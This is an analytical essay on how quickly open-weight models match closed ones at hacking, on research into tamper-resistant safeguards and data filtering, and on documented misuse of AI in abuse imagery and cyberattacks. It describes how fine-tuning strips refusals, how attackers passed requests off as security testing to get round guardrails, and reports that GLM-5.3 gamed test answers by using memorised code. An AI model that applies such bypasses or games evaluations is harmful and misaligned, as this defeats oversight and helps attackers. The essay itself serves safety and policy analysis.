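Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The two models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag between open and closed models did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, but defenders still had to plan for some date. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match these two between 7 August 2026, four months after the Mythos Preview announcement, and 23 November, seven months after the GPT-5.5 release. The longer lag of 2025, 6 to 10 months, would put the date between October 2026 and February 2027.

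In late July, even November might have looked early, since Kimi K3 had just failed to fully exploit any of the 41 flaws. Three weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. That put their release around the end of August, a little under five months after Mythos Preview.

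In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote at the end of September that open models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance. Kumari also reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of 100 tasks on an internal Anthropic test, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not succeeded on any.

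Anthropic sells closed models and has taken a side in the argument over open ones, so its word alone would not settle the matter, but independent evidence supports it. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI estimated GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, or level with where they were in April, counting back from its release. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's. Even Nathan Lambert, who thinks people exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, accepts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold "by all measures".

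Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index limited to hacking and places GLM-5.3 level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before the April jump. The security firm Irregular tested longer attacks, using 13 scenarios in which each stage depended on the one before. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it followed a progression the firm had first seen in GPT-5.2, from December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test that was not identical.

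By early December 2026, an open model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known browser flaws. The match came near the early end of the August-to-November range, and well before the dates implied by the 2025 lag. The evidence for long attacks is thinner and suggests that open models were still behind.

This is a modest success for forecasting from past lags. A range almost four months wide is not hard to hit, it was tested on only one jump, and someone judging by Irregular's scenarios could reasonably call it a miss. The forecast was still useful to defenders, because they would have been right to prepare for its earliest date and too late if they had relied on the average lag in 2025.

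Extrapolating from the best open model at the time would have given a worse forecast. If each attempt were independent, a model with GLM-5.3's success rate would match Kimi K3's score of 0 of 41 only about once in two hundred times, so GLM-5.3 was almost certainly a real advance on Kimi K3, provided the two sets of tests were similar. A different company made that advance and announced it within a month. The open frontier moves whenever any one of several developers gets a good result, so the weakness of one developer's model is little evidence of what a rival is about to release.

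A forecast of how far open models will trail closed ones also depends on whether companies keep publishing their models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but could have kept it closed after seeing what it could do. An estimate based on years when companies like Z.ai nearly always published will fail without warning if they stop.

### How long the preparation window lasts

The preparation window opens when defenders get a capability, which may be well before the public does, and starts to close when comparable open weights appear. For Mythos Preview, it lasted a little under five months, if GLM-5.3 was comparable. Z.ai's two-week delay made the window about a tenth longer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Organisations outside the programme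 did not get this head start, though they could benefit from the repairs.

Attackers who cannot run the largest models also have to wait longer for frontier capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

A five-month lag between closed and open models gives defenders enough time to find many flaws. But defenders who expect seven months and get four may lose most of the time they set aside for patching those flaws.

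### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of the lag disagree partly because developers can prepare for some benchmarks. Epoch notes that open models tend to trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. If so, an index built from public results understates the lag.

Remembering code from training can also make an open model look closer to a closed one than it is. In one of Irregular's tests, models had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined, the model relied partly on code it remembered. Sometimes this gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Closed models do this too, so it need not favour either side. But ExploitBench uses published flaws, and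 a model trained later is more likely to have seen them in its training data, which could favour a newer open model over an older closed one.

Strong benchmark scores also don't guarantee that a model is useful at work. DeepSeek-R1 scored well on benchmarks in early 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with it. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. On this account, the lag in 2026 is similar to the lag of about four months in early 2025, but the situation is quite different because the newer open models are good enough for people to pay for.

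Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If a model had the same chance of succeeding at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, Kimi K3's one success in ten would correspond to about 93% per step, and seven in ten to about 99%. Models with those two per-step rates would look almost the same on a narrow task with five attempts. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, but this compounding helps explain why AISI found a shorter lag on single tasks than on whole networks.

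How testers set up a model can matter as much as which model they choose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test that the Israeli firm A Security published on 23 November. The firm built new web applications, so no model could have trained on them, and ran the same team of four agents on each model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating all five closed models.

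This test suggests that a good set-up can make up for much of an open model's weakness on narrow tasks, but it doesn't show that the lag has vanished. A Security sells AI security products, its test included no Anthropic models, and every model worked from the same 100 leads, which left less for each model to plan. The choice of host also matters. A Security had to move DeepSeek to a different host after earlier runs kept falling back on alternatives.

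The lag also varies by subject. Open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch's test of visual reasoning, which uses photographs of furniture assembly. The gap looks smaller in software engineering. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 came second to Claude Fable 5 in FrontierSWE, a set of difficult programming projects. Less is known about biology, where a mistaken release could do the most damage. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a mix of hacking and biology tasks.

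The officially measured lag can differ from the one an attacker faces. AISI and CAISI switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in their tests. For a criminal with no special access to closed models, the best available hacking tool may therefore be an open model well below the frontier.

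### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Open developers have been catching up with much less computing power. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and training GPT-5 took about 7 × 10²⁵, or eleven times as many, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months later. American export controls aim to cause a shortage of chips, but a shortage has evidently not kept Moonshot from approaching the previous year's frontier. It could still lengthen the lag if closed developers increase their spending faster than open ones improve their efficiency.

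Distillation may be one source of those savings. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude Fable. The Decoder suggests this would explain why the model did well on general benchmarks but badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers copied from Claude would contain little about hacking. The explanation is plausible, but Kimi K3 would have the same results if Moonshot had put less effort into training it on exploits.

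GLM-5.3 is a reason not to rely on such filters to preserve the lag. Z.ai described it as a coding model with "emergent" hacking abilities, meaning that they came from other training. If that is right, a developer can produce much of this hacking ability by teaching a model to program well, using material that no filter would block.

Closed developers could also lengthen the lag by limiting their best models to a few trusted partners, since rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. But official estimates of the lag may then become less reliable, because Epoch's index includes only models with enough public results. If the best closed models are missing from the index, the measured lag could shrink while the real one grows, and governments might conclude that there was little of a lead left to protect.

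## Whether safety can be built into the weights

A lag of a few months would worry governments less if developers could publish a model that stayed safe no matter who used it. Developers lose their filters and monitoring when they release a model, so its safety would have to be built into the weights and remain after people modify them.

Even some training techniques that protect closed models cannot be used on open ones. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against harmful fine-tuning by when the developer applies them. A company that fine-tunes closed models for its customers can add safety examples to a customer's data, or repair the model afterwards. A developer that publishes weights has no control over later training, so it has to apply its defences before release. The non-profit research group EleutherAI argues in *Deep Ignorance* that most research on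 open weights has adapted techniques made for closed models, and that fine-tuning easily bypasses the resulting safeguards, sometimes by accident.

Developers can try to make a model that keeps refusing harmful requests, or one that lacks the knowledge to fulfil them. If a model has the knowledge but refuses to use it, an attacker only has to change its behaviour. Teaching a model the missing knowledge should take longer.

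### Training against simulated tampering

One way to make refusals last is to rehearse the attack during safety training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) is the paper behind a method of this kind called PATCHER. The developer first retrains a copy of the model on harmful examples and records how far each weight moves. Call the original weights θ and this movement δ. The developer then trains the original to answer safely both as it is and with the movement added, by minimising

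α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

Here L measures how badly the model predicts safe answers, and α sets how much the attacked version counts. The developer then simulates a new attack on the improved model and repeats the process. An older method, TAR, works similarly but simulates a new attack for every defensive step, so simulating long attacks takes too much compute. PATCHER reuses each simulated attack for many defensive steps.

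*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER and tests it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After retraining on one set of harmful examples, a model with ordinary safety training complied with 56% of harmful requests in a standard test, and the PATCHER version complied with 18%. After retraining on another set, the figures were 76% and 71%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in both cases.

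Inventors of protections against tampering often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. TamperBench is Hossain and colleagues' attempt at a common test. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had special defences. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings to find the most damaging one.

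The researchers scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because an attacker gains little from a model that complies but answers incorrectly. All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

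TAR did best of the defended models, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. It also cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18%, before anyone had attacked it. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer who wants people to use its model would probably not accept such a large loss of accuracy for so little protection.

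One explanation comes from Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), who surveyed fifteen defences in *A Few Steps Further* and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who moves the weights only a certain distance or trains for only a certain time. The developer has to fix the defence before release, but the attacker can examine the weights and then decide how long to train. Some of the defences try to stop harmful training from working, while others try to make it ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

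Zloczower and colleagues tested six of these defences on four models, with three training settings each, and ran the same attack for longer. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, though one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and in several runs the attacker got a harmful model only by making it less capable. On Llama 3.1, at the most aggressive setting, all six defended models finished within 0.013 points of the undefended model's harmfulness score.

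These defences still have some use. When Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack and tuned a defence called Booster against it, one model's harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Another defence reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, which would help a law firm that fine-tunes a model to write better contracts. Neither defence held up against a determined attacker. TamperBench has so far covered only defences that train models to refuse harmful requests, so its results are not evidence against attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models.

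### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first released in 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried removing dangerous material from the training data before the model could learn it. Their filter first searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Fewer than one document in ten contained two or more such terms. The stricter version of the filter removed all of these documents. In the milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents for the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones, such as advice to cover your cough. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

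They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, some with the filter and some without. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to answer without seeing the options, and their general ability did not suffer noticeably.

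O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models also resisted retraining more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences. The models remained substantially resistant throughout 10,000 steps of training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the filtered-out knowledge either, though it quickly undid the best of the older methods.

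The 300 million tokens that the filtered models withstood are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion they were originally trained on. If a training run cost $100 million, the same share would cost about $55,000. An attacker would have to spend more than that to defeat the filter completely, but a company or a state could afford much more. Filtering seems likely to stop casual abusers and small groups, provided no better-funded group restores the knowledge and shares the result.

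Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make unwanted knowledge harder to restore. They filtered the training data and interrupted training at intervals to push the weights away from whatever would help the model predict the unwanted text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For a model with a billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was meant to learn, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

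Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text, already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Researchers had not established how well this protection resists retraining, or whether larger models resist it better.

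Filtering has a more basic weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material supplied in the question, for example through a search tool. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's processing of such material helped, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. Filtering therefore protects best against people who would not know what to look for. A more capable model might also work out a missing fact from related ones, and tests of filtering so far provide little evidence about this because the models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5, a recent open model, scores 83%.

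### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering the training data also removes knowledge that legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, need. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but this would double the cost of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a paper from the technology company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, proposes a way to get both models from one training run.

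A method called GRAM adds a small block of extra weights to each layer of the model for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology block to predict the next word. The resulting correction always changes the virology block but only sometimes changes the general weights, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the block. When the model trains on ordinary text, the blocks are usually off, but occasionally one is on so that the model learns to work well with or without them. The developer can later delete the virology block and leave the rest.

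Roland and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge by comparing each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a first test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96. On one deleted topic, GRAM scored 0.61, and a model trained without the topic scored 0.65. Even a model trained without a topic scores fairly high, because most of the language in a story about aliens is the same as in any other story.

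They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, alongside a much larger body of general text. GRAM again came close to matching filtering, and one training run produced five versions of the model that would otherwise have needed five runs. When half the training data had no subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on the deleted subjects against filtering's 0.85 (lower is better). This matters because no developer can label everything in a training set correctly. Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text, whereas GRAM still puts most of what the model learns from it into the virology block.

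For an attacker, an open model without its virology block is much like a filtered one. GRAM benefits the developer, who can publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to vetted customers. This could make developers more willing to remove dangerous knowledge, because they would still have it themselves. Dario Amodei cited the research as promising in Anthropic's July statement, but Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

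Roland and colleagues tested retraining with only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models. They also do not know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that the gap between models with and without the deleted knowledge widened as they scaled from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and others have found the same for filtering. But they note in their blog post on the work that the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. This makes the trend less reassuring, because a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would care about its absolute ability in those subjects.

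GRAM also requires a developer to plan for removal before training begins. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) describe REX, a method for models that have already been trained. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers add new experts, train the model to send dangerous subjects to them, and then delete those experts. A second step scrambles how the model processes any dangerous knowledge that remains.

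The table shows the accuracy of three models on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25%. "Further training" means ordinary fine-tuning on data with no life sciences content.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, remainder scrambled | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Further training by the developer, before deleting the experts | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
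| Further training after deleting the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, where the result is far better than for any rival method they tested. But the last row is the relevant one for open release, because someone who downloads the model never has the deleted experts. In that row, harmless training restored much of the knowledge. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the knowledge returned almost exactly to its level after deletion alone, which suggests that further training undid the scrambling but not the deletion. Deletion therefore seems to give some lasting protection, though much less than the headline result suggests. It also reduced general ability somewhat. Qwen3.5's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health.

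Safety is probably easier to build into the weights for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still have a good general model, but it cannot leave out programming. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Hacking looks like such a skill, if Z.ai is right that GLM-5.3 acquired it as a by-product of learning to code. Jin and colleagues reduced their models' scores on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test to near chance, but a model could do badly on such a test and still be able to find and exploit a software flaw.

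### Testing the model an attacker would have

If safeguards in the weights are unreliable, testing a model with them in place will understate the danger. In 2025, OpenAI tested versions of gpt-oss that it had retrained as an attacker might. This was the first well-known release test to account for unreliable safeguards, and it set a useful precedent.

The retrained models stayed below OpenAI's thresholds, but a model can do that and still add to the risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of a human expert's estimated score. OpenAI's report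 concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available.

Later models also went through tests before release, including Z.ai's own evaluations of GLM-5.3 and the British and American tests of Kimi K3. Such tests measure the risk from open weights only if the testers also retrain the model or otherwise get past its refusals. Testers hardly needed this step to assess hacking by Kimi K3, because the model attempted the attacks without it.

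Testers also have to decide how capable an attacker to assume. Zhang proposes that developers state this in advance under six headings, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, money and time. Much of the disagreement about tamper resistance comes from leaving the attacker's capabilities vague. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their attacks as Roland and colleagues did. Without a stated attacker, "tamper-resistant" means little more than that the defence held until the researchers stopped testing it.

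No test before release can cover every later improvement to a model. Someone can combine a published model with better tools a year after its release, or retrain it with a technique that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. Because an open developer cannot add safeguards later, it has to allow some margin for these improvements in advance, and nobody has a good way to work out how large that margin should be.

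### How slow progress puts pressure on release

Open release is under pressure because models are quickly becoming more capable while safeguards inside the weights are improving slowly. A determined group can still remove refusals, and the more promising methods have been tested only on small models or against weak attackers. Until this changes, a developer should assume that someone will use whatever a model can do without safeguards, so the decision to publish is the last safeguard the developer controls.

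A developer could publish only models whose ability after retraining stays below a fixed limit. Suppose the frontier advances by g points a year, and better tamper resistance lets the developer publish models that are r points more capable each year without passing the limit. Once the frontier has passed the limit, the lag between the frontier and the best model the developer can publish grows by 1 − r/g years every year. The lag grows by a full year each year if tamper resistance does not improve, and by six months if it improves half as fast as capability. Open release could continue for a long time under this rule, but the released models would not be near the frontier.

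Uncertainty about safety is a bigger problem for open models than for closed ones. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It could still release the model because it could monitor users and tighten the safeguards later. An open-weight developer with the same result would have to either release the model despite the doubt or wait.

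Developers have not behaved this way. The lag has stayed at several months, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 despite its hacking ability. Either developers' limits are higher than the argument assumes or they do not apply them strictly. Slow safety progress therefore does not by itself end open release, but it strengthens the case for government limits and weakens the developers' best answer, which would be a working safeguard.

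The argument also assumes one fixed limit for every danger. Defenders can raise the limit by patching software or improving vaccine stocks, which makes a given capability less dangerous. And if filtering works better for biology than for hacking, a developer could publish a frontier model that passes a biological test because it has little knowledge of virology. Such a model would be less useful to some hospitals and laboratories, but it would still serve most people who want open weights.

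Filtering is also subject to the coordination problem, because an attacker can choose an equally capable model that another developer released without filtering. Better methods would make cooperation easier, but developers would still need to cooperate.

### What safety research needs from open weights

Restricting open weights could also slow the research that would make them safer. Nearly all the evidence on tamper resistance comes from people who could download a model and try to break its safeguards. Nobody can do this kind of work through an interface that returns only text. Hossain and colleagues needed 21 downloadable models, and Jin and colleagues needed three large ones whose internal structure they could alter. O'Brien and colleagues released their own filtered models so that others could study them.

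NVIDIA's industry letter makes a broader version of this claim, that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. In the statement published by Anthropic, Amodei replies that the opposite is at least as likely. There is some evidence for both views. Outsiders were able to expose weaknesses in one defence after another because they had the weights. A company testing its own product might not have found those weaknesses, or might not have published them. But Anthropic provided computing power for the larger experiments in the collaboration that produced GRAM, so progress does not depend entirely on open release.

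How much a restriction would hinder this research depends on which models it covered. Most of the experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which hardly anyone proposes to restrict. Research on data filtering depends even less on frontier weights, because researchers have to train models from scratch on data they control. They gain more from open training data than from another set of powerful weights, and Kimi K3 and similar models do not include their training data.

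Nobody knows whether results from small models hold near the frontier. Hossain and colleagues ran only preliminary trials on models above 8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues tested none above 5 billion. If governments keep large models closed until someone has shown that tamper resistance works on them, researchers will need another way to access the weights. Companies could let outside researchers retrain large models on the companies' own secure computers. That would preserve much of the research, but the researchers would need permission from the companies whose safeguards they were trying to break.

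## What misuse and defence have shown so far

Until safeguards inside the weights work, the case for open release depends partly on how people use models that lack them. In the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They wrote that open models let many separate teams find and repair flaws, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They admitted that modified copies of an open model are hard to trace, but thought openness might be one of the most important paths to safety.

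Dario Amodei replied within days in a statement Anthropic published. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He gave the example of a pandemic virus. An attacker might make one quickly, he argued, while defence takes years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

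The letter and Amodei could both be right, because the letter's main example is hacking and his is disease. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, even if many owners install it late, but vaccinating a country takes much longer.

Most of the people arguing also have something to gain. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia benefits if many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. OpenAI signed the letter anyway. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, admits that his own research depends on open models.

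### How to tell what openness adds

A criminal's use of an open model does not show that openness caused the harm, since he might have managed with a closed model or with none. The usual test is marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, break into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
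2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Criminals sent scam emails long before language models existed, and spam filters catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote them. An open model that writes good scam emails may therefore add little harm. Analysts comparing open and closed models also cannot assume that a closed model would have refused, because its safeguards sometimes fail.

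Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They then analysed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that find software flaws automatically, because attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models, though the finding on sexual images did not favour their employers.

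Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree mainly about the fifth step, how easily defenders could respond. The framework helps locate that disagreement, but it is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and any unforeseen dangers.

Researchers have been slow to measure how much risk open models add. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with what was already available. Such evaluations can exaggerate what a release adds. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), testers also rarely measure what a model can do after malicious retraining. Leaving this out can understate what a release adds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats the added risk of open models as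 unknown.

### Abusive imagery

The clearest harm from open models is sexual imagery of children. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before.

The total amount of material grew less than the jump in videos suggests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 images and videos across 2024 and 2025, which implies about 7,000 for 2024. On these figures, the number of still images fell, which fits the analysts' impression that offenders were moving to video. The counts also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports. The charity says new open-source video models "may also have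 contributed" to the rise in videos.

Offenders' behaviour is evidence that openness matters here. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source models their "tool of choice" because the models run on their own computers without moderation. Some offender forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company could trace them. In December 2025 one forum offered 202 small files that adapt an open model to produce particular kinds of abusive image, some of them imitating known victims. The files work offline and are easy to pass on, so removing them from one website achieves little.

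Kapoor and colleagues note that people had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, but an adapted open model makes this much easier for someone without editing skills. The charity has also seen companies launch closed image tools without adequate safeguards. A company can fix its own service after release, but it can't change a model that an offender has already downloaded.

Restrictions on models near the frontier would barely reduce this harm, because many image generators are small enough to run on a phone and offenders already have them. Kapoor and colleagues think it is more feasible to target the distribution of the images and of models adapted for abuse. The best-documented case against open weights therefore concerns models that most proposals to restrict large language models would not cover.

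### Cybercrime

Criminals on hacking forums also want models that no company can monitor, but in early 2026 few had found one worth using. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes forum members of every skill level trying to run open models themselves. They estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000 and complained of hallucinations. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive". Most stayed with commercial models and looked for ways around the safeguards.

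VoidLink, the most advanced malware in that review, was also made with a commercial product. A single developer used a paid coding tool from ByteDance to produce more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, the sellers of a hacking toolkit called Xanthorox advertised it as "self-hosted AI", but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Transmit Security cites a count by the security firm CrowdStrike in which criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT six and a half times as often as any other model. This also suggests that criminals favour commercial products, although mentions don't measure use.

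DeepSeek's open-weight models began to appear regularly in reports of attacks in July. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used them against Asian organisations. In August, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. CrowdStrike also found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson).

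The FBI gave the fullest account in an alert of 13 November, which The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* summarises. ARTEX is an open-source program that uses a language model to automate an attack, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. Attackers had used it since at least August, and sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours after choosing a target. They broke into financial institutions in South Korea and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Most of the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that the FBI examined relied on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family.

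None of this shows that the attackers needed the weights. They could use DeepSeek's models through an online service, and ARTEX connects to outside providers because it has no model of its own. Amazon found one group of ARTEX users accessing models with stolen keys, which they would not have needed to run the models themselves. The FBI attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its ability, its low price and its lack of visible guardrails when an attacker described the work as security testing. A closed model that was equally cheap and lax would presumably have worked as well.

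Openness may still have helped the attackers indirectly. Because anyone can host DeepSeek's models, competition keeps the price down, and if DeepSeek tightened controls on its own service, attackers could move to a less strict host. ARTEX also shows how little withdrawing code after release achieves. Its developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading, and in early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

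People who make child abuse imagery choose open models because no company can watch them. Hackers use whatever works, and in the documented cases they often used a closed model, or an open one that they may have accessed through someone else's servers.

That pattern may not last, because the early complaints were about weak models. An article in Lawfare describes an unskilled attacker who got Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to do most of the hacking. It claims, without a test, that the attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. This is plausible given how quickly open models have caught up on narrow hacking tasks. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that Irregular set it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated flaw-finding as low, assuming that defenders would keep better tools and that the balance would not change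 dramatically. Selected defenders got Mythos Preview first, but that lead lasted only until GLM-5.3 came out.

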